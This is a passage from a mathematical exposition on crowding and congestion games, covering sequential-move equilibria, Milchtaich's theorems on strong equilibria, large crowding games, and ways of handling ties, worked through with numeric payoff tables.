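We still need to show that this option isn't $x$. Starting from $C(x,y)$, we add a player on $x'$. This raises exactly one option's count, which in this case is $y$'s, so $x$ has as many users as before. We then remove the player on $y$ and move the player on $x$ to $y'$. Neither step can add users to $x$. The players are now on $x'$ and $y'$, and $x$ has no more users than it had in $C(x,y)$. A similar chain of comparisons shows that the option that loses a user isn't $x'$.

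In the second case, player 2 switches from $y$ to $y'$ even though $y$ would be no more crowded than before. Player 2 preferred $y$ to $y'$ when player 1 was on $x$, and $y$ is now at least as good as it was, so $y'$ must have fewer users than player 2 would have found there before. Therefore, if player 1 returned from $x'$ to $x$ while player 2 stayed on $y'$, then $y'$ would gain a user. This is the first case with the two switches exchanged, so the first case also settles which option gains and which loses in the reversed switch.

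The second case needs the assumption that there are no ties, because an indifferent player 2 could otherwise switch from $y$ to $y'$ even though neither had changed.

Both cases occur in the two-road game. The first case arises if driver 1 switches from A to B, because driver 2's planned choice of B would then put two drivers there. With driver 2 removed, driver 3 would take A, leaving one driver on each road. When driver 2 returns and takes A, the counts are two and one, as they were before driver 1 switched. The second case arises if driver 1 switches from B to A. Driver 2 could stay on A and still share it with only one other driver, because driver 3 would move to B. But B would now give driver 2 the full 7 instead of 4, so driver 2 goes there.

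### Existence without a potential

Theorem 1 implies that every crowding game has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. The proof puts the players in an arbitrary order, but they need not move in any order in the simultaneous game.

Rosenthal's proof that an equilibrium exists in his own games uses the potential $P$ and is much shorter. It works whether players choose single roads or sets of resources. A player who gives up a resource removes the last term of that resource's sum, which is the payoff the player was getting there, and a player who takes up a resource adds the payoff the player will now get. Each profitable switch therefore raises $P$, and since there are finitely many outcomes, players who keep making such switches, one at a time, must eventually stop.

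A potential doesn't guarantee that sequential play will lead to an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Network routing games are Rosenthal games and so have a potential, but their subgame perfect outcomes may not be such equilibria, according to *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* (2022). Crowding games generally have no potential, yet they are sequentially solvable.

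The reason they have none is visible in the sum for each resource. Its $m$-th term is the payoff to a user when $m$ players share the resource, and it has to be the same number whichever player that is. Suppose that two drivers each get 5 on either road when alone there. Driver 1 hates company and gets 1 when sharing, while driver 2 hardly minds and gets 4. Both start on A, and they make four switches:

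| Switch | Driver's payoff before | Driver's payoff after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| driver 1 to B | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| driver 2 to B | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| driver 1 back to A | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| driver 2 back to A | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The drivers are back where they began, but the changes add up to 6 instead of 0, so the game has no potential. If both drivers disliked sharing a road to the same degree, the changes would add up to 0.

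With only two options, a property weaker than having a potential still holds. Milchtaich showed in 1996 that profitable switches cannot form a cycle. Suppose they did, and consider the moment when the number of players on option 2 reaches its maximum. The player who has just moved there prefers it to option 1 even at this count. At every other moment in the cycle, option 2 is no more crowded and option 1 no less, so this player never wants to switch back, as a cycle would require.

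With three options, players can keep switching in a cycle for ever, even if each always moves to the best option available. This takes at least three players. The two-player cycle in the first section relied on players who sometimes chose the second-best improvement. Milchtaich's example works if each player gets 7 from their favourite option when alone and 1 when sharing it, 5 from their second choice when alone and 2 when sharing it, and always 0 from the third. Player 1 ranks the options 3, 2, 1, player 2 ranks them 1, 3, 2, and player 3 ranks them 2, 1, 3.

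| Options of players 1, 2, 3 | Next switch | Mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | player 1 to option 3 | from 5 to 7 |
| 3, 1, 1 | player 2 to option 3 | from 1 to 2 |
| 3, 3, 1 | player 3 to option 2 | from 5 to 7 |
| 3, 3, 2 | player 1 to option 2 | from 1 to 2 |
| 2, 3, 2 | player 2 to option 1 | from 5 to 7 |
| 2, 1, 2 | player 3 to option 1 | from 1 to 2 |

The last switch restores the first row. If the same three players choose once each, in any order, and look ahead, each takes their favourite and gets 7, and nobody wants to switch.

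But the cycle continues only if the players switch in exactly this order. If player 2 moved first from the top row, for example, player 2 would go to option 3, everybody would be alone, and the game would be at an equilibrium. Milchtaich proved that from any starting point in a crowding game with $r$ options, some sequence of at most $rn(n+1)/2$ best replies leads to an equilibrium. So if the next player to move is chosen at random, the players eventually reach an equilibrium with probability one.

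### Letting players in one at a time

Milchtaich proved in 1996, without using a potential or a game tree, that every crowding game has a pure equilibrium. The proof starts with one player on their best option, then adds the others one at a time, restoring equilibrium after each arrival.

Suppose that the players already present are in equilibrium and a newcomer takes the best option available. That option now has one more user than before, and somebody on it may want to leave. If so, one such player moves to their best option, which then has the extra user, and so on. At each step, only one option has more users than it had before the newcomer came.

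A player who has moved in this chain never wants to move again. The new option was the best when the player chose it, even though it was at its most crowded and all the others were at their least crowded, so nothing later in the chain can make it compare less favourably. Every player therefore moves at most once per arrival, and the chain ends with nobody wanting to switch. Admitting all $n$ players takes at most $n(n+1)/2$ moves, which is 5,050 for a hundred players.

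An example with two drivers shows how this differs from backward induction. Driver 1 gets 5 on road A alone and 1 when sharing it, and 4 on road B alone and 2 when sharing it. Driver 2 gets 9 on A alone and 8 when sharing it, and 3 on B alone and 2 when sharing it. Driver 1 arrives first and takes A. Driver 2 then also takes A, which lowers driver 1's payoff to 1. Driver 1 moves to B and gets 4, and the drivers are in equilibrium.

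If each driver could move only once, greedy choice would leave both on A, which fails the test. Greedy choice passed the test in the two-road game, where the drivers had identical payoffs. When all users of a road get the same payoff, none of them gains by switching if the last one to join doesn't. That driver found the road at least as good as any other when joining, and the other roads can only have become more crowded since. With player-specific payoffs, an earlier arrival may want to switch even if the last to join does not. Under backward induction, driver 1 avoids this by foreseeing that driver 2 will take A in any case, and takes B at once.

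According to *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* (2024), Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking later extended the existence result for pure Nash equilibria from games in which each player picks a single resource to games in which players pick sets of resources, still with their own payoff functions. The result holds when each player's permitted sets form the bases of a matroid, as they do for a player who may use any two of five machines.

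## Finding the equilibria that no order of moves can produce

By Theorem 1, every order of moves in a crowding game leads to at least one equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In the two-road game, each of the three equilibria comes from some order. Some other crowding games have equilibria that no order produces.

### Two players in each other's place

The smallest example has two players and two options. These numbers fit the inequalities that Milchtaich gives.

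| | Option 1 alone | Option 2 alone | Sharing either option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Player 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

In the outcome (1,2), player 1 takes option 1 and player 2 takes option 2. Each player has their favourite option and gets 3, so (1,2) is a Nash equilibrium. In (2,1), each player gets only 2, but a player who switched alone would have to share an option and would get −1, so (2,1) is also a Nash equilibrium.

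Suppose player 1 moves first. If player 1 takes option 1, player 2 takes option 2, and player 1 gets 3. If player 1 takes option 2, player 2 takes option 1 (2 is better than −1), and player 1 gets 2. Player 1 therefore takes option 1. By the same reasoning, player 2 takes option 2 when moving first. Both orders end in (1,2), and only an empty threat could keep the players at (2,1).

In (2,1) both players would like to trade places, but neither can do it alone. Moving in turn avoids this outcome, because the first mover takes the better place and the other player then prefers the one left free.

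### Strong equilibria

Robert Aumann (1959) called an equilibrium strong if no group of players can all gain by changing their choices together. The equilibrium (2,1) is not strong because both players gain by swapping choices.

In a crowding game, every profitable group move from a Nash equilibrium is a rearrangement of this kind. Suppose a group moves and some option $j$ ends up with more users than before. Then at least one member $i$ has switched to $j$, which now has at least $n_j+1$ users, so $i$ gets at most $S_{ij}(n_j+1)$. By the equilibrium condition, that is no more than $i$ had at the start, so $i$ has not gained. A profitable group move therefore cannot add users to any option, and since the number of players is fixed, no option can lose users either.

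Players outside the group keep the same option with the same number of users, so their payoffs do not change. The new outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, because every player gets at least as much as before, and a player $i$ who switches alone to $j$ would still get $S_{ij}(n_j+1)$, which is no more than $i$'s old payoff.

One outcome Pareto dominates another if it makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. By this argument, any equilibrium that is not strong is Pareto dominated by another equilibrium, so an equilibrium that no other equilibrium dominates is strong. Every crowding game has such an equilibrium, because there are finitely many outcomes and a chain of equilibria in which each dominates the one before must end.

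In generic games the converse also holds. If another equilibrium dominates $\sigma$, each player whose option differs between the two strictly prefers the new one, since there are no ties, so these players form a group that gains by switching together. With ties this can fail. If player 2 in the example instead gets 2 from either option when alone, then (1,2) dominates (2,1), with payoffs of 3 and 2 against 2 and 2, but (2,1) is strong because player 2 gains nothing from the swap. It is also a sequential-move equilibrium, because if player 2 moves first and breaks the tie by taking option 1, player 1 takes option 2.

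### Theorem 2

Milchtaich's Theorem 2 states that every strong equilibrium of a crowding game is a sequential-move equilibrium. The proof constructs an order of moves that produces it.

Take a strong equilibrium $\sigma$ of a generic crowding game, with counts $n_j$. Say that player $i$ envies player $k$ if $i$ would get more on $k$'s option, at its present count, than on his or her own:

$$S_{i\sigma_i}(n_{\sigma_i}) < S_{i\sigma_k}(n_{\sigma_k}).$$

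Draw an arrow from each player to everyone he or she envies. The arrows cannot form a cycle. If they did, each player on the cycle could move to the option of the player he or she envies. The number of players on each option would stay the same, so all the players who moved would gain, which is impossible in a strong equilibrium. Following the arrows from any player must therefore lead to a player who envies nobody. Call this player 1 and let player 1 move first.

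Once player 1 has chosen $\sigma_1$, the other players' choices form a strong equilibrium of the remaining subgame, since any group that could gain by switching together in the subgame could also do so in the whole game. The subgame has one player fewer, so by induction the other players make those choices when they move in some order.

It remains to check that player 1 wants to take $\sigma_1$. For every other option $j$,

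$$S_{1\sigma_1}(n_{\sigma_1}) > S_{1j}(\max\{1, n_j\}).$$

If somebody uses $j$, this inequality holds because player 1 does not envy that person. If nobody does, the inequality is the equilibrium condition. It is strict because the game has no ties. Now suppose player 1 took $j$ instead. By the lemma behind Theorem 1, an option never ends up with fewer users than it had when the first mover switches to it, so $j$ would have at least $n_j$ users, and at least one because player 1 is there. Player 1 would then get at most the right-hand side, so $\sigma_1$ is better.

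The theorem extends to games with ties through a small change to the payoffs, as Theorem 1 does. Here the change must favour $\sigma$ so that $\sigma$ remains a strong equilibrium, for instance by adding a tiny bonus to each player's payoff from their option in $\sigma$. Still smaller changes then break any remaining ties.

The proof also gives a way to test whether a Nash equilibrium is strong, by repeatedly removing a player who envies none of the players still present. If everybody can be removed, the equilibrium is strong, and the order of removal is an order of moves that yields it. If at some point every remaining player envies another remaining player, their envy arrows contain a cycle and the equilibrium is not strong. In the two-road outcome BAA, drivers 2 and 3 get 6 and envy driver 1, who gets 7, so driver 1 goes first. A player removed later may still envy someone removed earlier,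 but the earlier player has already moved, and joining that player would add one more user.

When all players have the same payoffs, the arrows always run from a lower payoff to a higher one, so they cannot form a cycle. Every Nash equilibrium is then strong, and no equilibrium drops out. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Strong and Correlated Strong Equilibria in Monotone Congestion Games* credits this result to Holzman and Law-Yone, who proved it for games in which some players may not be allowed to use every option.

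An equilibrium that fails the test is easy to repair. Hoefer and Skopalik, in *On the Complexity of Pareto-optimal Nash and Strong Equilibria*, keep the number of players on each option fixed and treat each player's place on an option as a seat. They then assign players to these seats at the lowest total cost, allowing each player to keep the present option or move to a better one. The result is a strong equilibrium, so every Nash equilibrium of a crowding game is at most one joint move away from a strong one. The calculation takes polynomial time, so the work does not grow exponentially with the size of the game.

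### A dominated equilibrium that one order produces

The converse of Theorem 2 is false. Milchtaich gives a counterexample with three players and three options, again using inequalities. The numbers in the table below satisfy them. Each cell lists a player's payoffs when one, two or three players use the option.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3, −1, −1 | 2, 1, −2 | −3, −3, −3 |
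| Player 2 | −1, −1, −1 | 2, −2, −2 | 1, −3, −3 |
| Player 3 | 2, 1, −1 | 3, −2, −2 | −3, −3, −3 |

The simultaneous game has two equilibria, (1,3,2) with payoffs 3, 1 and 3, and (2,3,1) with payoffs 2, 1 and 2. The second is not strong, because players 1 and 3 would both gain by swapping their choices, which gives (1,3,2).

Let the players move in the order 1, 2, 3. Player 1 never takes option 3, which always pays −3, so six cases matter.

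| Player 1 takes | Player 2 takes | Player 3 replies | Payoffs to 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1, −1, 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1, 2, 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3, 1, 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2, −1, 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1, −2, 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2, 1, 2 |

If player 1 takes option 1, player 2 does best with option 2, for a payoff of 2. Player 3 then shares option 1 with player 1 for a payoff of 1, because sharing option 2 with player 2 would give −2. Player 1 ends up with −1. If player 1 takes option 2, player 2 takes option 3, player 3 has option 1 alone, and player 1 gets 2. So player 1 takes option 2, and the outcome is (2,3,1), the equilibrium that players 1 and 3 both like less.

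Player 1 cannot hold on to option 1 because player 3 is willing to share it, and player 2 can exploit this by taking option 2 before player 3 does. This outcome depends on that exact order of moves, and backward induction gives (1,3,2) in each of the other five orders. If player 3 moves second, for example, player 3 takes option 2 and player 2 is left with option 3.

Such a case needs at least three players. With two players, if an equilibrium is not strong, both players would rather swap options. If the first mover takes the other's option, the second mover does best by taking the one left free, which they prefer to their old option even when they have the old one to themselves. The first mover therefore gains, so the original equilibrium cannot be the outcome. With two players, the sequential-move equilibria are exactly the strong ones.

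With more players, an equilibrium that passes the envy test needs no further checking, but some order of moves may still produce one that fails. Finding out requires solving the game for one order after another until an order produces the equilibrium or all have failed. With ten players there can be up to 3,628,800 orders to try.

### Equilibria that do not depend on the order

Rosenthal (1991), in *A note on robustness of equilibria with respect to commitment opportunities*, asked which equilibria would remain if players could commit early. As van Damme and Hurkens (1993) describe his definition in *Commitment robust equilibria and endogenous timing*, an equilibrium of a two-player game is commitment robust if neither player could do better by moving first and letting the other see the move. Milchtaich adapts the term to crowding games with any number of players, where an equilibrium is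 commitment robust if it is the game's only sequential-move equilibrium.

Theorem 2 implies that a commitment robust equilibrium must Pareto dominate every other equilibrium. From any other equilibrium, we can move repeatedly to one that dominates it until we reach one that no equilibrium dominates. This equilibrium is strong, so some order of moves produces it, and it must therefore be the commitment robust one. The equilibrium (1,2) of the two-player example meets this condition. None of the three equilibria in the two-road game does, since each gives a different driver the 7.

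The condition is not sufficient. In the three-player game, (1,3,2) dominates the only other equilibrium, but the order 1, 2, 3 leads to a different outcome. Whether players reach an equilibrium may therefore depend on who moves first, even if that equilibrium is best for everybody.

Van Damme and Hurkens doubt that fixed orders are always the right comparison, because in many situations nobody has fixed the order. They study a two-period game in which each player decides when to move. Players who move in the same period don't see each other's choices, and a player who waits sees any earlier move. Under a mild condition on ties, every pure equilibrium of the original two-player game is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium of the timing game.

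The poor equilibrium (2,1) can arise when both players commit immediately. If player 1 expects player 2 to commit to option 1 straight away, player 1 gets 2 by committing to option 2, 2 by waiting, and −1 by committing to option 1. Player 2 is in the same position, so neither gains by deviating, although either would have gained by being the only one to move early.

They also explain why such an outcome is fragile. Suppose both players are sure that they would play (2,1) if both waited. Player 1 then never does worse by waiting than by committing to option 2, and does better if player 2 has committed to option 2. By the same argument, player 2 has no reason to commit to option 1. Player 1 can therefore take option 1 immediately without risk and get 3. This reasoning assumes that players may make mistakes in the first period but not in the second, a combination that van Damme and Hurkens call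 somewhat artificial.

### Games with many players

The number of equilibria that sequential play can remove depends on how many there were to begin with. In one extreme case there are as many options as players, and everybody would rather have any option alone than share. Any assignment that gives each player a different option is then an equilibrium, so five players have 120 equilibria. Sequential play becomes serial dictatorship, in which players take turns picking their favourite remaining option. Brandt, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Majoritarian Assignment Rules*, recall the known result that some picking order produces an assignment if and only if it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other assignment is better for someone and worse for no one. Only one of the 120 equilibria therefore remains if the five players have different favourites, while all 120 remain if they rank the options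 alike.

The results change when many players share each option and each has little effect on the crowding. Milchtaich (2000), in *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games*, replaces each player with $m$ copies, each of which adds only $1/m$ as much to the crowding. To apply this to the two-player example, let each payoff depend on the share $x$ of all players who use the option. Copies of player 1 get $7-8x$ on option 1 and $5-6x$ on option 2, and copies of player 2 get the same payoffs with the options swapped. With one copy of each player, $x$ is 1/2 for a player alone on an option and 1 when both share it, which gives the original payoffs of 3 or 2 alone and −1 shared.

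If all copies of player 1 choose option 2 and all copies of player 2 choose option 1, everybody gets 2. A copy of player 1 that moves alone to option 1 raises that option's share to $1/2 + 1/(2m)$ and gets $3-4/m$.

| Copies of each player | Payoff after moving alone | Still an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 2 | yes |
| 5 | 2.2 | no |

With five or more copies, the only equilibrium is the one in which every player has their favourite option. The poor equilibrium existed only because a player who switched alone made the new option noticeably more crowded.

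In the limit, which Milchtaich calls a large crowding game, a single player has no effect on crowding. A player who envied another could switch to that player's option, so nobody envies anybody in equilibrium. Milchtaich proves that if payoffs fall continuously and strictly as an option's share of players rises, then the share of players on each option and the payoff of each player are the same in every equilibrium.

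The proof compares two supposed equilibria. Let $A$ be the set of options that are more crowded in the first than in the second. Anyone who uses an option in $A$ in the first equilibrium must be worse off there, since the same option is better in the second. Anyone worse off in the first must use an option in $A$ in the second, since every other option is at least as good in the first. So everyone who uses an option in $A$ in the first equilibrium also uses one in the second, and $A$ cannot be more crowded in the first.

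If each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, no equilibrium can Pareto dominate another, so the refinement cannot use payoffs to choose among them. Milchtaich also proves that the equilibrium itself is unique in almost all large crowding games, in a precise topological sense of "almost all". The equilibria of the games with $m$ copies then approach it as $m$ grows.

Kalai (2004) reaches a similar conclusion in *Large Robust Games*. He shows that when there are many players and each cares mainly about the others' overall numbers, the equilibria of the simultaneous game remain equilibria under sequential play, early commitments and chances to revise a choice. An earlier draft makes clear that this requires payoffs to vary continuously. So a large crowding game has few equilibria to tell apart, and changing the order of moves does little to exclude any of them. The refinement has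 the most scope to exclude equilibria when a few players with different tastes compete for places that hold one or two people each.

Having many players does not by itself remove that room. A thousand people choosing among a thousand single parking spaces are in the same position as the five players with 120 equilibria, because each space is either free or taken. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) proves, for Rosenthal's games, that equilibria approach those of the limit game as the number of players goes to infinity and each player's weight goes to zero. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) notes that this may take a very large number of players. Milchtaich's own convergence results concern particular sequences of games, and he only conjectures that most crowding games with many players have a small set of equilibria.

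## Dealing with players who are indifferent between options

When a crowding game has ties, Theorem 1 guarantees only that at least one of its subgame perfect equilibria leads to a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Milchtaich notes that others may not but gives no example, though one can be constructed with only two players.

### A threat that costs nothing

Player 1 chooses first among options A, B and C, and player 2 follows. Anyone who shares B or C gets 0.

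| | A alone | A shared | B alone | C alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Whether player 1 takes A or B, player 2 gets 2 from either A or C. Backward induction therefore allows player 2 to choose either reply in each case, and player 1's best choice depends on those replies.

| Player 2's reply to A | Player 2's reply to B | Outcome | Payoffs | Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game? |
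|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A or C | (A,C) | 5, 2 | yes |
| A | A | (B,A) | 3, 2 | yes |
| A | C | (B,C) | 3, 2 | no |

In (B,C), player 1 avoids A because player 2 might share it, so nobody uses A. If player 2 stayed on C, player 1 would move to A and get 5 instead of 3.

Driver 3's threat in the two-road game was not credible because carrying it out would have left driver 3 worse off. Here player 2 loses nothing by joining player 1 on A, so player 2's threat to do so is credible.

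Now raise player 2's payoff from C to 2.1. Player 2 then takes C whether player 1 has taken A or B, and the outcome is (A,C). Lower it to 1.9 and player 2 always takes A, so player 1 retreats to B and the outcome is (B,A). Neither change gives (B,C), and no other small change can do so in a crowding game. To make both of player 2's replies strictly best, we would need

$$S_{2A}(2) > S_{2C}(1) > S_{2A}(1),$$

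which means that player 2 would rather share A than have it alone.

Player 2 gets 2 in all three outcomes, so the threat to join player 1 at A hurts player 1 without helping anyone. The threat becomes valuable if player 2 gets 4 from having A alone. If C is worth 2.1, the outcome is (A,C) and player 2 gets 2.1. If C is worth 1.9, player 1 knows that player 2 will choose A whatever player 1 does, so player 1 takes B and player 2 gets 4. Player 2 is therefore better off when C is worth 1.9 than when it is worth 2.1. If C is worth exactly 2, both outcomes are subgame perfect. Tranaes (1998), in *Tie-Breaking in Games of Perfect Information*, argues that ties matter strategically when they represent credible threats or promises. He breaks ties according to these effects and shows that in finite games some subgame perfect equilibria always remain.

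Ties can also take away the advantage of moving first. Groenland and Schäfer consider an odd number of players who choose between two identical resources, where each player's cost is the number of players on their resource. With three players, if the first two choose different resources, player 3 has a cost of 2 on either one. Suppose player 3 always joins player 1 in that case. Player 2 then avoids player 1 and has a cost of 1, while player 1 has a cost of 2 on either resource. In the two-road game, by contrast, the first mover always got the best place.

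### The bike and the metro

In a second example from Groenland and Schäfer, two players travel to the same place. The metro takes 6 minutes. The only bike takes 3 minutes with one rider and 5 with two. Each rider then walks the rest of the way, by a short path that takes 1 minute or a scenic one that takes 2. Both players care only about their own travel time. Each cell gives the times of players 1 and 2.

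| Player 1's route | Player 2: bike, long path | Player 2: bike, short path | Player 2: metro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike, long path | 7, 7 | 7, 6 | 5, 6 |
| Bike, short path | 6, 7 | 6, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Metro | 6, 5 | 6, 4 | 6, 6 |

The long path is a minute slower for a cyclist than the short one whatever the other person does, so no cyclist takes it in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

Now let player 1 announce a whole route first. If player 1 takes the bike, by either path, player 2 needs 6 minutes either by metro or by sharing the bike and walking the short path. Suppose player 2 plans to take the metro if player 1 picks the long path and the bike if player 1 picks the short one. Player 1 then needs 5 minutes by the long path and 6 by any other route, so player 1 takes the long path and player 2 takes the metro. With player 2 on the metro, player 1 could have arrived a minute earlier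 by the short path.

If the metro took 5.9 minutes, player 2 would take it whichever path player 1 chose, so player 1 would walk the short path and arrive in 4 minutes. If it took 6.1 minutes, player 2 would share the bike whichever path player 1 chose, and both would walk the short path and arrive in 6 minutes. The long walk is ruled out for the same reason as (B,C). Player 2 would prefer the metro in one case and the bike in the other only if player 2 walked the short path faster in company than alone.

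### Listing every outcome

One way to handle ties is to report every subgame perfect outcome. Running backward induction once for each combination of choices at the ties finds them all, but twenty separate two-way ties require about a million runs.

If only the outcomes matter, one pass through the tree is enough. For each history, keep the set of outcomes that can follow it. Let $E(h,j)$ be the set that can follow if player $i$, moving after history $h$, picks option $j$, and let $u_i(o)$ be player $i$'s payoff in outcome $o$. Then player $i$ can be sure of

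$$v = \max_j \; \min_{o \in E(h,j)} u_i(o),$$

the best of the worst payoffs. Keep every outcome that gives player $i$ at least $v$ and discard the rest. This works because later players' replies to one option do not restrict their replies to another, so each outcome may rely on the worst reply to every option that player $i$ passes up.

In the game with options A, B and C, player 1's worst payoffs from these options are 1, 3 and 0, so $v$ is 3. The pass keeps (A,C), (B,A) and (B,C) and discards (A,A), where player 1 gets only 1. In the travel game, player 1's worst time is 7 minutes by the long path and 6 by either the short path or the metro. Player 1 takes 6 minutes or less in four outcomes, and of these only the one with the long walk fails the test of the simultaneous game.

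A full list of subgame perfect equilibrium outcomes is the safest answer when checking someone else's solution, because a proposed outcome may be correct even if breaking a tie differently would rule it out. The list may, however, be too long to serve as a prediction.

Listing all the subgame perfect equilibria sometimes shows that ties hardly matter. In the ultimatum game, one player claims a whole-number percentage of some good, and both players get nothing if the other rejects the claim. The responder is indifferent only when the claim is 100. Apt and Simon show that this game has two subgame perfect equilibria, one in which the first player claims 100 and one in which the first player claims 99, and the responder accepts in both. They also show that all subgame perfect equilibria have the same payoffs if, whenever one player is indifferent between two strategies with the others' strategies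 fixed, everybody else is indifferent too. Congestion games seldom meet this condition, because a player who changes option usually changes the congestion for somebody else.

### Breaking the ties

Another approach is to change the payoffs slightly until no ties remain. Paes Leme and colleagues point out that a small random change is enough in their cost-sharing games. In a crowding game, removing the ties leaves a single subgame perfect outcome, which is also a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, as in the proof of Theorem 1. Exact ties are unlikely when payoffs come from measurements, so a slightly different game may describe the situation just as well.

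The random change has to be the same for all of a player's payoffs from one option. If we added separate noise to player 2's payoffs from A alone, A shared and C alone, which all equal 2, A shared would come out highest and A alone lowest with probability 1/6. Player 2 would then prefer sharing A to having it alone, and (B,C) would be the only subgame perfect outcome.

Outside crowding games, removing ties may not help. In *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing*, Correa, de Jong and colleagues describe a two-driver road network with a subgame perfect outcome that fails the test. Slight changes to the costs can make that outcome the only subgame perfect one.

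In *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, Megiddo (2023) objects to small payoff changes for a different reason. An indifferent player's choice may matter a great deal to other players, so they need a better reason to expect it than an arbitrary change in payoffs. In the paper's first example, lowering player 2's payoff from 2.1 to 1.9 reduces player 1's payoff by two points.

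Megiddo would look at the other players' payoffs instead. He calls a choice friendly if, among the options that are best for the chooser, it is the best for the other player. A friendly player 2 would answer A with C, and the outcome would be (A,C). But always being friendly can be a poor policy. In Megiddo's example, player 1 picks one of two situations. Player 2 gets 1 in one of them and 0 in the other. In both, player 2 also decides whether player 1 gets 1 or 0, and this decision doesn't affect player 2's own payoff. If player 2 is always friendly, player 1 gets 1 either way and has no reason to pick the situation that player 2 prefers. If player 2 is friendly only if player 1 was friendly, player 1 has a reason to pick that situation, and both get 1.

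A modeller who knows something about the players' habits can fix a tie-breaking rule. Groenland and Schäfer define such a rule as a ranking of the options that a player follows whenever there is a tie, so each order of moves has one outcome. If player 2 ranks C above A, the outcome is (A,C), and if player 2 ranks A above C, it is (B,A). No ranking gives (B,C), because player 2 would have to favour A after one history and C after another. In any crowding game, following a ranking has the same effect as adding tiny bonuses to the options, with larger bonuses for those ranked higher. The bonuses remove the ties, so the outcome is always a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

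Breaking ties by a ranking that all players share can help in other kinds of game too. In a consensus game, each player picks left or right and incurs a penalty for every neighbour on the other side. Suppose player 3 is a neighbour of players 1 and 2 but cares more about player 2, and players 1 and 2 are not neighbours. Player 3 moves last and copies player 2, so player 2 is indifferent between the sides. If player 2 always picks the side that player 1 did not, player 1 ends up alone. Groenland and Schäfer prove that if all players in a consensus game break ties towards the same side, they all choose it and nobody incurs a penalty.

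Giessler, Mamageishvili and colleagues (2016), in *Sequential Solutions in Machine Scheduling Games*, allow a tie-breaking rule to depend on what the other players have done, which makes outcomes like (B,C) possible again. In their games, the players are jobs that choose machines in turn, and each prefers a lower total load on its machine. To see whether one of their results needed ties, they wrote down inequalities that make every planned choice strictly best and looked for processing times that satisfy them. They found solutions for 8 and 11 jobs, so the result doesn't need ties in those cases. The same check on (B,C) leads to the impossible chain of inequalities above, so that outcome does depend on a tie.

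### Assuming the worst

Reporting the worst subgame perfect outcome avoids the need to predict how players will break ties. Paes Leme and colleagues do this when they measure how much sequential play can harm a group. If even the worst outcome is acceptable, it doesn't matter how players break ties. But that outcome may require several indifferent players to make exactly the choices that hurt someone else. Correa and colleagues say that their highest-cost routing example relies crucially on bad tie-breaking, and the same game has a subgame perfect equilibrium with the lowest possible total cost.

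### Foreseeing how a tie will break

Every subgame perfect equilibrium of the first example assumes that player 1 knows what player 2 would do after A, but player 1 cannot infer this from the payoffs. If player 1 thinks that player 2 will join with probability $p$, A is worth $5 - 4p$ on average and B is worth 3. Player 1 should take A if $p$ is below one half and B if it is above.

Giessler and colleagues handle indifference by assuming that all players know one another's tie-breaking rules. This is reasonable if the rules are public, as they might be for software agents, or if the players have all watched one another choose before. Groenland and Schäfer regard the need for this assumption as a weakness of subgame perfection, because without it a player would have to be clairvoyant. This weakness is one of their reasons for studying players who look only a few moves ahead.

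A wrong guess about how an indifferent player will choose leads to an outcome that is not subgame perfect. Suppose player 1 solves the game, finds the equilibrium with outcome (A,C) and chooses A. Player 2 then solves the remaining game, finds a tie and also chooses A. Each choice belongs to some subgame perfect equilibrium, but no single equilibrium contains both. The payoffs are 1 and 2, although player 1 could have guaranteed 3.

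Groenland and Schäfer give a similar example with costs. Player 1 chooses between resources $r$ and $s$, and player 2 then chooses between $s$ and $t$. Using $r$ or $s$ costs each player twice the number of players on that resource, and $t$ always costs 4. If player 2 would respond to $s$ with $t$, player 1's cost is 2 on either resource, so player 1 may choose $s$. Player 2's cost is then 4 on either resource, so player 2 may choose $s$ instead of $t$, which raises player 1's cost to 4.

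With ties, a simulation that solves the game afresh before each move and breaks ties at random can produce (A,A), because the plan may change from one move to the next. This cannot happen in a generic game, where solving the rest of the game again always gives the same plan. To avoid the problem, the program should settle the choice after every history once, before the first move, and then keep to it.

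## Recognising games in which the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium

Theorem 1, which guarantees a subgame perfect outcome that is also an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, covers only crowding games. Its proof relies on three features of those games: each player picks exactly one option, every user adds one to the count, and no player's payoff from an option rises as more players choose it. If any one of these features is missing, even a game's only subgame perfect outcome can fail the $+1$ test.

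### Paying to block another player

In Rosenthal's games, each player picks a set of resources and receives the sum of their payoffs. Milchtaich gives a three-player example in which every player has the same five sets to choose from: {1}, {2}, {3}, {1,4} and {2,3,4}. A resource's payoff never rises as more players use it.

| Resource | One user | Two users | Three users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | below −10 |
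| 2 | 3 | below −10 | below −10 |
| 3 | 2 | below −10 | below −10 |
| 4 | −1 | below −10 | below −10 |

Resource 4 is useless in itself, since it costs a lone user 1 and two users far more. A player who picks {1,4} therefore gets at least 1 less than they would get from {1}, whatever the others do.

Suppose that player 1 takes {1}. Player 2 then does best with {2,3,4}, which is worth 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, while {2} is worth 3. Player 3 would lose heavily by using resource 2, 3 or 4, so player 3 joins player 1 on resource 1, and both get 0.

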